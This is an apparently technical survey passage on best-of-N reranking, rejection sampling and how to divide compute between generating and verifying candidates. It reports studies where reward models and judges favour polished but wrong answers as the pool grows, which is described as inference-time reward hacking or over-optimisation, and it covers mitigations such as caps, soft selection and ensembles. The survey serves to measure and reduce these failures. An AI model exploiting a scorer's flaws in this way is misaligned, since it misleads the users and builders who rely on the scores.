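Gui and colleagues tested 13 real reward models against known answers on five tasks from the PPE benchmark, giving 65 pairings of reward model and task. The tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, Python programming and instruction following. Each task had about 500 prompts, with 32 candidates per prompt. Four models from 2024, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, generated the candidates.

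In six of the pairings, all on the programming task MBPP+, the four highest-scoring candidates were less accurate than the average of all 32.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairs ordered correctly | Best N | Points lost between best N and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
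| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |

Only Eurus shows a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron are harmful from the second candidate on. Their losses remained significant after a correction for testing many pairings, but those for Skywork-Llama and InternLM2-1.8B did not. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent a loss.

The second column of the table helps explain these failures. None of the six reward models orders correct and wrong programs much better than chance, and four do worse. They are bad at judging code in general, whereas the worrying case in theory is a reward model that is good on average and bad only among the candidates it scores highest. Gui and colleagues found that the share of pairs ordered correctly was about as good as their measure of the top tail at predicting where fewer candidates would help.

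The failures also depended on the generator. On MBPP+, the programs that Eurus ranked highest were 13.0 points more accurate than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them and 12.7 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models in the table also helped with some generators and hurt with others.

The shape of the score distribution was not a useful warning sign. Kwa and colleagues had earlier examined the scores that the same Starling model gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores were close to normally distributed, and a search for token sequences with extreme scores found no scores large enough to suggest heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues took this as a sign that the errors were light-tailed too.

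That may well be true for ordinary chat, but light-tailed errors are not enough if they are larger on wrong answers. In Gui and colleagues' data, the spread of the highest scores did worse than chance at predicting which pairings would fail. A builder needs labels to find out which candidates are at the top.

Reranking can also fail because the system presents candidates to the reward model incorrectly. Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and scored them with the Tulu-3 8B reward model. When the reward model received both the question and the answer, accuracy showed no clear decline up to 256 candidates. When it received only the answer, formatted as though the user had written it, accuracy peaked at four candidates and was 6.0 points lower at 256.

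The clear decline in accuracy disappeared when the input used the normal chat format with a placeholder in place of the question, so the missing question was not the whole cause. When accuracy falls with N, the input format is therefore worth checking before replacing the reward model.

### Errors added on purpose

Robot control allows a cleaner test because the experimenters can choose the verifier's errors. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, used π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements of a robot arm. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short movements. A physics simulator predicted each movement's result and scored it for progress and safety, and the arm carried out the highest-scoring movement.

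Khattar and colleagues simulated the arm itself, so they always knew the true result. They added errors only to the verifier's predictions, either by randomly shifting the predicted positions of objects by about 10 cm or by making the predicted arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands.

Over all 60 task cases, larger pools still helped a little. Going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty verifiers and to 49.8% with a perfect one. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the faulty verifiers and to 4.5% with the perfect one. The faulty verifiers therefore achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

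Results did get worse on some groups of tasks. On the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, with an over-responsive predicted arm, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% and violations rose from 10% to 18% as the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75. Khattar and colleagues chose such groups after seeing the results, and each figure comes from 50 episodes. With more repetitions, safe completion fell by about as much, from 77% to 64%. The verifier's score for the selected movements also fell over this range, so this isn't a clear case of the score rising while quality declines.

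A frying-pan task shows the divergence more directly, although the robot almost never completed it at any N. As the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, the average predicted score of the chosen movement rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while the accurate simulator's score for the same movements fell from 0.004 to slightly below zero.

Khattar and colleagues went back to saved decisions, discarded every movement that the faulty verifier predicted to be unsafe, and picked the remaining one with the most predicted progress. The verifier had wrongly predicted the chosen movement to be safe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75 candidates.

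Part of this increase may come from the count leaving out 268 decisions in which none of the first five candidates looked safe. The rest comes from having more candidates to choose from. Each additional movement may cause a collision that the predictions miss, and a stricter safety rule can't remove such movements because it relies on the same predictions.

### What confidently wrong answers look like

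The wrong answers that get chosen are often well presented. Gui and colleagues compared the highest-scoring wrong programs on MBPP+ with the other wrong programs, for the six reward models that failed on that benchmark. The highest-scoring programs were typically about 13% longer and had three more lines. They were 13 percentage points more likely to include an explanation outside the code, and slightly more likely to be valid Python and to have a docstring. They were 13 points less likely to contain examples or assertions, which might have exposed the mistake.

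These correlations don't prove that the reward models rewarded length or explanations. The six results also aren't independent, because all six reward models scored the same programs. As a check, Gui and colleagues included a baseline that scores answers only by their verbosity, and its top-ranked candidates were worse than average on all five tasks.

Shorter answers sometimes score higher, though. In the failed MATH-500 test where the Tulu reward model received only the answers, the top 1% of candidates were shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations, and were less likely to give a final answer in the expected form. Correcting only for length would miss this kind of failure.

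In mathematical reasoning, a false step can be as fluent as a true one. Bamba and colleagues' *Reward Under Attack* (2025) altered reasoning in ways that either preserved or changed its meaning, then scored it with process reward models. According to Gui and colleagues, the paper found that fluent but corrupted steps could keep high scores. Taşaltı and colleagues saw a similar weakness in language-model judges, which accepted solutions with a number changed in the middle.

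Some wrong answers fool nearly every judge. Iyengar tested eight judges on 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers, all written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and a third of the answers fooled at least six judges. On average, the judges accepted 51% of the wrong answers. If they had made their mistakes independently at that rate, only about 15% of the answers would have fooled at least six.

The 11,015 answers came from 100 attempts at each problem, so many probably repeat the same mistake on the same hard problem. This makes the figure less useful for estimating how many different mistakes the judges will accept, but no less relevant to reranking, because a pool of candidates from one generator contains the same kind of repeats. If most judges score a common mistake highly, it will take many of the top places, and adding more judges can make the selection worse.

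### Are these failures rare?

Gui and colleagues' results partly support the reasonable objection that most of this is theory and that current reward models seldom make larger pools harmful. In 59 of the 65 pairings, the top four candidates were better than average. On MATH-500 and on GSM8K's grade-school problems, four reward models that received the full question and answer showed no statistically clear decline up to 256 candidates.

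Almost all the failures were on code, but one pairing on the science questions of GPQA also fell below average when Gui and colleagues looked at the top two candidates instead of the top four. They also split each task's prompts in half, chose a maximum N on one half and tested it on the other. Limiting N clearly helped in nine of 130 such tests, including one on GPQA.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, provide stronger evidence against the objection. They drew up to 512 candidates per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project to choose among them.

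| Task | Highest accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

None of these is a programming task. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to unusual responses that score well because of formatting and other surface patterns. The fall on BigBench-Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, is so large that a different formatting problem probably contributed. Many of its questions are multiple choice, so even guessing should score above 1.7%. The chosen responses may often have contained no answer the grader could read. That would still be a failure of selection, but it would be weak evidence about whether the reward model can recognise bad reasoning.

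The decline on GSM8K is harder to dismiss. Yu and colleagues found the same rise and fall there with two small reward models from the Skywork family. Gui and colleagues also tested one of these, a one-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, but its decline was under one point and not statistically clear. Yu and colleagues used a different generator and twice as many candidates, and either difference could explain why the results differ.

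The objection is therefore reasonable for pools of about 32 candidates on questions with checkable answers, provided the reward model can rank that kind of answer at all. It is weaker for pools of several hundred, because a test with 32 candidates provides almost no information about the top 0.2% of scores, from which best-of-512 picks its winner about 64% of the time. Neither study covers open-ended writing, which has no answer key, or the largest developers' private scoring models.

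## Dividing a budget between more candidates and better checking

Generating and checking candidates both use compute, so a builder with a fixed budget can either generate more candidates or use a better check on each one. Raising the acceptance threshold also uses more compute, even though the verifier does the same work on each candidate, because the system rejects more candidates and has to generate replacements.

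### What a stricter threshold costs

With generator accuracy p and true and false positive rates t and f, as before, each draw under rejection sampling passes with probability tp + f(1 − p). The expected number of draws before one passes is therefore

$$C = \frac{1}{tp + f(1-p)}$$

The table applies this to a question that the generator answers correctly 20% of the time.

| Verifier | t | f | Expected draws | Precision |
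|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient threshold | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 43% |
| Strict threshold | 0.4 | 0.02 | 10.4 | 83% |
| Perfect verifier | 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 100% |

The strict threshold nearly doubles precision but requires more than four times as many draws. Dorner and colleagues point out that accuracy under rejection sampling equals C × p × t, which explains the extra draws. The 10.4 draws contain about two correct answers on average, but the strict threshold rejects 60% of correct answers, whereas a perfect verifier would stop at the first one.

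A better verifier can therefore save enough draws to offset its extra compute. Suppose one has t = 0.9 and f = 0.04. It reaches 85% precision with 4.7 draws, about the same precision as the strict threshold with less than half the draws. If the old check takes almost no compute, the better verifier uses less compute overall as long as one of its checks takes less than about 1.2 times as much as one generation. A short test suite for a long agent run easily meets that condition, but a judge that writes pages of reasoning about a one-line answer may not.

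On hard questions, where the generator is right only 2% of the time, the strict threshold needs 36 draws on average and precision is only 29%. In a test set split evenly between these questions and the easier ones, the hard half would use 78% of all draws. A cap on the number of draws limits this but causes more abstentions.

### Stopping early or drawing a fixed number

Best-of-N generates all N candidates even when the first one is excellent. With a perfect verifier and a probability p = 0.2 that each candidate is correct, rejection sampling uses five draws on average and is always right, while best-of-5 is right only 67% of the time. Rejection sampling stops at the first correct candidate, so the draws it saves on some runs can go to runs that need more than five.

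Dorner and colleagues proved that rejection sampling keeps this advantage with an imperfect verifier if the verifier's ROC curve is concave, meaning that a higher score is never weaker evidence of a correct answer than a lower one. In that case, when the threshold makes the expected number of draws on a question equal to N, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N on that question.

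The condition excludes over-optimisation. In the previous section's invented example, the reward model's top 2% of candidates were mostly polished wrong answers. With that model, at an average of six draws, rejection sampling is right 68% of the time and best-of-6 is right 64% of the time. At an average of 50 draws, only the top 2% can pass the threshold, so rejection sampling is right 10% of the time. Best-of-50 still returns a candidate from below the top 2% in about a third of runs, so it is right 35% of the time.

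Dorner and colleagues also compared rejection sampling with best-of-N on all of GSM8K and MATH-500, using Qwen3 models as generator and verifiers. They allowed rejection sampling at most 25 draws and counted an abstention as wrong. At the same average number of draws, rejection sampling was more accurate with few draws, and best-of-N caught up as compute increased. This fits their theory, in which both methods approach the same limit. The advantage of rejection sampling is therefore largest when a system can make only a few draws per question.

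Drawing one candidate at a time is slow, but a system can draw in small batches and stop after the first batch that contains an accepted candidate. In the example with a perfect verifier, batches of four would raise the average number of draws from five to 6.8 but reduce the average number of rounds from five to 1.7.

Iyengar simulated early stopping on CodeContests from measured success and error rates, with the public tests as the verifier. Stopping at the first accepted program gave nearly the same success rate as a fixed plan and used 5% to 25% less of the budget. Spending the savings on unsolved problems, and choosing the generator afresh for each draw, raised success by 0.56 points on average. The gain was small because the generators never solved most of these problems. The savings in a live system could differ from these simulated ones.

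### Strict filters need large pools

When the number of draws is capped, a strict threshold often leaves the system with nothing to return. The table uses the lenient and strict thresholds from the example with p = 0.2 and counts an abstention as a failure. A randomly chosen candidate would be correct 20% of the time at any N.

| N | Selected accuracy, lenient | Selected accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|
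| 1 | 18% | 8% |
| 3 | 35% | 22% |
| 7 | 42% | 42% |
| 20 | 43% | 72% |

With one candidate, both filters do worse than no filter, because a filter can only remove the single answer. The strict threshold starts to outperform the lenient one at seven candidates.

Iyengar found the same pattern with real patches. A coding agent resolved 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified issues with one attempt. Filtering out patches that a language-model verifier scored below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, so the filter discarded nearly a quarter of the correct patches. The best policy changed with the number of attempts. Iyengar's planning method used pilot data to set a threshold for each number of attempts. It used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter filter for four or more.

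This loss comes from treating an abstention as no better than a wrong patch. A team that has to review every patch by hand may prefer the filtered system because fewer of its patches are wrong. If any answer is better than none, the system can return the highest-scoring candidate when none passes, as best-of-N does automatically. In Iyengar's data, best-of-N began to outperform fixed thresholds at two attempts.

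### When asking more judges helps

A builder can also spend more on checking by asking several judges about each candidate and accepting it if most of them approve. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the true and false positive rates of a majority vote over k calls. Iyengar proved that k calls give a higher precision ceiling than one call exactly when

$$\frac{T_k}{T_1} > \frac{F_k}{F_1}$$

Voting helps only if it raises the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. It can raise both rates at once, because it amplifies the verdict most judges already give.

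In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of the candidates are correct. Each verifier call has a 75% chance of accepting a wrong answer from one group, which makes up 60% of the wrong answers, and a 5% chance of accepting any other wrong answer. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers on average. A majority vote over a very large number of calls accepts all of the first group and none of the rest, so the false positive rate rises to 60%.

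Whether majority voting over repeated verifier calls raises or lowers the ceiling on accuracy depends on how consistently the verifier accepts each correct answer. If 90% of correct answers pass every call and the others never pass, voting can't increase their acceptance, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If each correct answer has a 60% chance of passing any one call, a majority vote over many calls accepts nearly all of them. The ceiling then rises from 46% to 53%, even though the vote accepts more wrong answers than a single call.

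The condition fits Iyengar's results with real judges. Making nine calls instead of one changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points on MATH-500 but raised it by up to 4.8 points on GPQA. Each call went to one of the eight judges, chosen at random. The table gives the change from one call to nine.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
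| Effect on the precision ceiling | lower on 61% of questions | higher on 86% of questions |
| Average ceiling | about 72%, unchanged | 57% to 64% |

A vote among the judges doesn't help on MATH-500 because they make too many of the same mistakes. Their mistakes vary more on GPQA, where the vote removes a quarter of the wrong acceptances.

These comparisons hold the number of candidates constant, but extra judge calls use budget that could have gone to more candidates. If a judge call uses as much of the budget as a generation, 64 units cover 32 candidates with one call each or only six with nine calls each. Over a range of budgets on GPQA, always making nine calls per candidate scored 3.8 points below the best plan in hindsight, and always making one call scored 2.6 points below it. Even where voting over several calls improves the verifier, the right number of calls depends on the budget.

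A builder who averages the judges' error rates over all questions before calculating the gain can overestimate it. On GPQA, Iyengar used such averages to forecast a gain of 10.0 points at N = 64, but the measured gain was 4.8. Calculating the gain for each pilot question and then averaging gave 4.6. The first forecast was too high because the judges' error rates vary with the difficulty of the question.

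### Fixed rules and plans from a pilot

In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide compute between generating solutions and checking them, using a single generator and a verifier that reasons in writing before giving its verdict. Iyengar reports that the best number of solutions grew with compute C as $C^{0.57}$, and the best number of verifications per solution as $C^{0.39}$. With 100 times the compute, a builder would draw about 14 times as many solutions and check each one about six times as often.

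The results on MATH-500 and GPQA are a reason to doubt that one pair of exponents suits every task. With the same judges, extra checks help a lot on one benchmark and not at all on the other.

Iyengar's alternative, SPLIT, uses a labelled pilot to choose the plan. The builder typically draws 32 candidates per question from each available generator and records which are correct and which the verifier accepts. SPLIT estimates how solve rates and error rates vary across questions, including how much the generators' failures overlap. It then predicts the accuracy of the selected answers for every combination of generators, candidates, judge calls and thresholds that fits the budget, and picks the best.

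Iyengar ran the pilot on half the questions and tested the chosen plan on the other half. The table gives the points lost compared with the best plan in hindsight, averaged over budgets. The first two columns use a simulated verifier and the last two use real judges.

| Rule | MATH | CodeContests | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Exponents from Singhi and colleagues, adapted | 11.95 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
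| Always use the strongest generator | 12.35 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Always one judge call | – | – | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine judge calls | – | – | 1.69 | 3.84 |

The two losses of about 12 points on MATH look worse for simple rules than they are. Both rules required Llama-3-70B, and the smallest budgets were too small for even one answer from it, so the rules returned nothing. SPLIT generated three answers with the 8-billion-parameter model instead and reached 36%. Any sensible builder would have done the same without a planning method. Iyengar also had to adapt the exponents to a choice between generators, which Singhi and colleagues did not study, so this column is weak evidence about their original result. The loss of 1.20 points on GPQA is a fairer comparison.

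The simple rule beat SPLIT on CodeContests and MATH-500, but by margins too small to matter. The way tokens are counted against the budget can also favour a simple rule. When Iyengar counted every token equally whatever the model's size, or weighted tokens roughly by how long a large model takes to answer, always using the strongest generator was the best plan on CodeContests with real tests, beating SPLIT by about half a point.

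SPLIT chooses well even when its forecasts are far off. On MATH, its largest forecast error averaged 11.1 points, yet it lost only 0.54 points. If every plan's forecast is 10 points too high, the best plan still has the highest forecast, so only differences between the errors can lead to a bad choice. These differences appear when the model leaves out something important. Treating errors as independent raised the loss on MATH from 0.54 points to 1.69. On SWE-bench Verified patches, using the same verifier error rates for every issue lost 2.36 points, hardly better than the 2.62 lost by a fixed threshold of 0.5. Letting the rates vary by issue cut the loss to 0.33.

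The budgets in these tests don't include the pilot. For CodeContests, the pilot used 6,720 labeled programs, 32 from each of three generators on each of 70 problems. A system that will answer millions of questions can easily save more compute than the pilot used, but one that will answer a few hundred probably can't. A builder choosing among only four or five plans could skip the statistical model and measure each plan directly on the pilot, if the pilot has enough candidates per question.

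### Combining weak verifiers and distilling them

Extra compute for checking can go to different judges instead of more calls to the same ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* introduces Weaver, which combines 33 open reward models and judges and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. Learning such weights normally takes a lot of labelled data. When only 1% of the data was labelled, the accuracy of weighted ensembles dropped by about 20% on average.

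Weaver estimates the verifiers' accuracy mostly from how often they agree. It first turns every score into an accept or reject vote and drops the least informative verifiers. If verifiers i and j make independent errors, the probability that both accept a candidate is

$$\pi\, t_i t_j + (1-\pi)\, f_i f_j$$

where π is the share of correct candidates. The left-out labels are not needed to observe how often two verifiers accept the same candidate. With many pairs of verifiers, these agreement rates and each verifier's overall acceptance rate are enough to estimate all the error rates. The method needs labels only for π, which it estimates from about 1% of the questions.

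The method's weak point is its assumption that the verifiers' errors are independent. Verifiers that make the same mistakes often agree with one another, so the method can overestimate their accuracy.

The table gives the reported results with 100 candidates from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 78.0% | 42.9% |
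| Plain average of ten top-ranked reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% |

An unweighted average of ten reward models did worse than taking the first candidate, so adding verifiers does not by itself improve selection. Weaver closed most of the selection gap on both sets.

The 72.1% is about 29 points above the roughly 43% that Iyengar found for Weaver's scores on GPQA. Iyengar used 646 GPQA questions and candidates from the older Llama 3.1, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap is large enough to justify a pilot before relying on the higher figure. One variant of Weaver fits separate weights for groups of questions with similar shares of correct candidates. A live system doesn't know that share for a new question, so its gains may not carry over.

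Running more than 30 verifiers on every candidate takes a lot of compute. To reduce it, the Weaver team trained a model of about 400 million parameters to predict the combined score from the question and answer alone, a technique called distillation. On GPQA Diamond, the small model kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance. The team trained it on 80% of the benchmark's data and tested it on the rest, so it would probably need retraining for a different subject.

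The reported compute for 100 candidates fell from 35.35 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations) to 1.01, a saving of 97%. The paper gives 99.97%, probably because that figure leaves out the compute used to generate the answers. Checking with the small model adds only 0.57% to the compute for generation, so any further saving has to come from drawing fewer candidates.

### Filtering before the full check

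A cheap filter can also remove weak candidates before an expensive verifier sees them. If the filter costs $c_1$ per candidate and passes a share s of them to a verifier that costs $c_2$, the average cost of checking is

$$c_1 + s\,c_2$$

The filter saves money if $c_1 < (1 - s)c_2$, but the second verifier can't recover any correct candidate that the filter removes.

Coding agents are a good example of this trade-off, because reading an agent's full record of commands and outputs can take as much compute as producing it. In *LatentSift*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the open coding agent DeepSWE-Preview with 16 attempts per issue. Generating the attempts took about 850,000 tokens, and checking them took over a million. In the standard procedure, a language model scores all 16 attempts, and the higher-scoring half go through two rounds of tests. The system then returns the highest-scoring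 attempt that remains.

Han and colleagues replaced the first scoring step with a filter that needs no further tokens. The filter compares the generator's hidden states (the internal values a model computes as it reads and writes) from each attempt with those from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed training runs, and favours attempts that look more like the successes. It ranks attempts separately on the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the outputs it received, takes the lowest of the three rankings, and averages that with a ranking from a small trained scorer. The language-model verifier reads only the eight or fewer attempts that remain after the filter and the tests.

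| Agent | Checking tokens per issue, standard | With the filter | Issues resolved, standard | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | 1,035,000 | 392,000 | 59.3% | 60.1% |
| R2E-Gym 32B | 600,000 | 305,000 | 46.6% | 47.7% |
| CWM | 930,000 | 467,000 | 54.2% | 54.2% |

The filter cut the tokens used for checking by 49% to 62%. Including generation, DeepSWE-Preview's total token use fell by about a third. The saved tokens would be enough to generate about 12 more attempts per issue, not counting the tokens needed to check them. The rise in resolved issues is less certain, since 0.8 points on a 500-issue benchmark is four issues. For the R2E-Gym agent, the full procedure with a different language-model verifier resolved 49.7% of issues, two points more than the filter, but used twice as many tokens for checking.

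On issues where DeepSWE-Preview had produced at least one correct patch, the filter kept at least one 97.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the language model it replaced. Keeping eight of the 16 attempts at random would have done so 93.2% of the time, because most solvable issues had several correct patches. The filter improves on chance by only 4.5 percentage points. When only one of the 16 patches is correct, random filtering would keep it half the time, and the average over all solvable issues doesn't show how often the filter keeps it.

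Keeping the attempts with the fewest steps is a far simpler rule, and for the R2E-Gym agent it worked almost as well as the hidden-state filter, with 47.6% of issues resolved against 47.7%. The gap was larger for DeepSWE-Preview, at 58.4% against 60.1%. The simpler rule is worth trying first, especially since many commercial models don't give builders access to their hidden states.

### How many documents to rerank

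Document search involves a similar choice. A fast first stage retrieves a list of documents, and a slower reranker picks the ones to pass to a language model. Retrieving a longer list raises recall, the share of relevant documents retrieved, but the list takes more compute to rerank and contains more irrelevant documents to reject.

*Drowning in Documents* (2024) showed that rerankers can improve results at first and then make them worse as they score more documents. A recent reranker shows signs of the same limit. In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), Liu, Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to choose a useful set of documents for an agent that answers questions by searching the web. When they varied the number of documents the model received from 10 to 50, longer lists generally helped, but the gains levelled off or reversed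 beyond 30 documents on WebWalkerQA, which tests finding information across websites, and beyond 40 on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several articles.

Liu and colleagues suggest that most relevant documents are already near the top of the list and that very long inputs make the reranker less accurate. The second cause differs from over-optimisation in best-of-N because this reranker reads the whole list at once, so adding documents can change how it orders the rest. A reward model that scores answers one by one gives each answer the same score whatever the other candidates are.

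Another possible explanation is that Liu and colleagues trained the reranker on lists of 10 to 40 documents, so a list of 50 was longer than any in its training data. The WebWalkerQA test also had only 200 questions, which makes a change of two or three points hard to distinguish from chance. The thresholds of 30 and 40 could therefore be quite different for another system or test.

With 30 documents, reranking raised accuracy on WebWalkerQA from 44.5% for the original search results to 58.0%. Better checking also reduced the number of later searches. On a set of health questions, the agent made 2.9 searches per question with this reranker and 3.2 to 3.4 with two others.

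In *SciRet*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report that results got worse when they reranked abstracts of COVID-19 papers with a small model trained on web searches. In a collection of 1,000 papers, the share of relevant documents among the top five fell from 60% to 40%. They attribute the drop to the difference between web pages and scientific text.

The experiment can't establish that, because Apurba and colleagues labelled the top three results of the system without the reranker as the relevant ones. That system has a perfect score by construction, and any change to its top three counts as an error, even if the reranker moved a better paper to the top. The scores therefore measure how much the reranker disagrees with the first stage. They acknowledge the circularity, and they tested only 15 questions.

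Testing for real harm requires labels that favour neither system. To get them, a builder can merge the top results from both orderings, hide which system ranked each one, and have people mark the relevant ones. Repeating this for lists of 10, 30 and 100 documents would show whether a longer list fails to bring in new relevant documents or the reranker fails to pick them out.

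## Selection rules that limit the harm from errors

When adding candidates makes the returned answers worse, a builder can change the selection rule without changing the generator or the reward model. Most alternatives to best-of-N rely less on the single highest score. This helps when the top scores are wrong but lowers accuracy when they are right, so the choice of rule depends on the errors the builder has measured.

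### A cap on the number of candidates

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer candidates. Gui and colleagues chose the cap from labelled data, starting from 32 candidates per prompt:

1. Split the labelled prompts into two halves.
2. On one half, compare the accuracy of the four highest-scoring candidates with the average accuracy of all 32.
3. If the top four are worse, compute best-of-N accuracy at N = 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 and adopt the best N. Otherwise keep 32.
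4. Measure the gain on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

Capping the number of candidates, N, adds no compute at inference time and usually saves some, but it assumes that one N suits every question. Choosing the cap also requires labelled candidates with scores near the 1 − 1/N quantile, because the gain from one more candidate depends mostly on how accuracy changes there. For example, deciding whether to go beyond 50 candidates requires labelled candidates around the 98th percentile of scores.

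Over all 65 pairings of reward model and task, the cap raised accuracy by 0.85 points on average compared with always using 32 candidates. Nearly all of this came from the six pairings whose highest-scoring candidates were worse than average, where the cap gained 9.2 points on average; it changed almost nothing elsewhere. For Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron, the three with the largest losses, the best N was 1, which means ignoring the reward model. Most of the benefit therefore came from identifying where not to rerank, and the result is little evidence of how a cap would work with a reward model that is generally accurate but misjudges the candidates it scores highest.

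### Choosing at random among high scores

Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and returns candidate i, with score $s_i$, with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\beta s_j}}$$

At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and as β grows the rule approaches best-of-N. The rule needs no extra generation or scoring, but the right β depends on how widely the scores spread. Gui and colleagues avoided this dependence by replacing scores with ranks, and chose β on the labelled half of the prompts. Their version gained an average of 0.68 points over the 65 pairings and 9.2 on the six bad ones, so it must have lost about 0.2 points on average on the other 59. The difference between their version and the cap is too small to be statistically clear.

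*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* introduces a rule called Best-of-Poisson. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates that many candidates plus one, and returns the highest-scoring one. For any given rise in the average score, one distribution of answers stays closest to the generator's own, as measured by KL divergence, but sampling from it directly takes far too much compute. Best-of-Poisson approximates that distribution using μ + 1 candidates on average, and if the scores are uniformly distributed, its divergence is within 0.007 of the minimum. It is nearly optimal for the score but not for true quality, so a large μ still causes over-optimisation.

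The same paper's HedgeTune procedure sets N, β or μ. The builder collects answers that have both a score and a trustworthy quality label, converts the scores to ranks u between 0 and 1, and finds the setting at which expected quality stops rising. With Q(u) for average quality at rank u, the condition for best-of-N is

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

For the invented reward model whose top 2% of candidates were mostly polished wrong answers, the best N is 5.96, which rounds to the six found to be best earlier. For soft best-of-N, the best β is the one at which quality and rank have zero covariance among the answers the rule returns, so the builder keeps raising β as long as the higher-ranked of those answers tend to be better.

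In one test, the researchers reversed the relation between score and quality in the top 5% of 60,000 responses to a single prompt. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N with a tuned β gave about 10% higher average quality than best-of-N with the same number of candidates. A cap would also have recovered some of that quality. In a second test, with small reward models trained on another reward model's preferences, tuned soft selection reached the peak quality and avoided the later decline. Calibration can use a stronger model's verdicts as quality labels, but it will set β too high if that model shares the reward model's mistakes.

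Khattar and colleagues tried four values of β on their robot arm, with 75 candidate movements at each decision. The table compares best-of-N with the β value that did well for each kind of verifier error.

| Verifier error | Best-of-75: safe completion | Violations | Soft selection: safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm predicted to respond too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% (β = 16) | 5.2% |
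| Arm predicted to respond too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% (β = 8) | 7.2% |
| Noise in predicted object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% (β = 2) | 8.2% |

No single β was best for both measures under every type of error. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so a gap of four points could be partly luck, especially because these values of β were picked for their results on the same episodes. Two of the soft results also exceed the 49.8% that best-of-75 reached with a perfect verifier. If that isn't chance, the scoring rule must be an imperfect guide to finishing the task, which is plausible because it covers only the next five control steps.

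Khattar and colleagues also refitted the weights on the safety and progress scores. With the original weights, safe completion on the hardest tasks near simulated human hands fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75. With the new weights, it rose from 80% to 86%. But on the held-out tasks with the weakly responding arm, the new weights made results worse on both measures.

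### Votes and ensembles

When final answers can be compared, a score-weighted vote adds up the scores of all candidates that give the same answer and returns the answer with the largest total. In a large pool, that total is proportional to the answer's frequency times its average score. Suppose the right answer comes up 20% of the time with an average score of 0.8, and one wrong answer comes up 30% of the time with an average score of 0.5. The weighted vote returns the right answer, by 0.16 to 0.15, but a plain majority vote would return the wrong one.

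One extreme score can't decide a weighted vote as long as scores have an upper limit, as probabilities and ranks do. But a rare correct answer can't win either, as Yue and Qu's geometry experiments showed. When both are possible, a vote is usually better than soft selection. If the right answer has 60% of the total weight, the vote always returns it, while soft selection with the same weights returns it 60% of the time.

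An ensemble scores each candidate with several reward models. The system can then rank candidates by the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty that grows with the models' disagreement. Coste and colleagues tested all three in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality, and found that the last two, which are more cautious, nearly eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-N. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced the problem but did not remove it, because all the reward models made some of the same mistakes.

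A short calculation shows how much shared mistakes matter. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of K models has an error variance of

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

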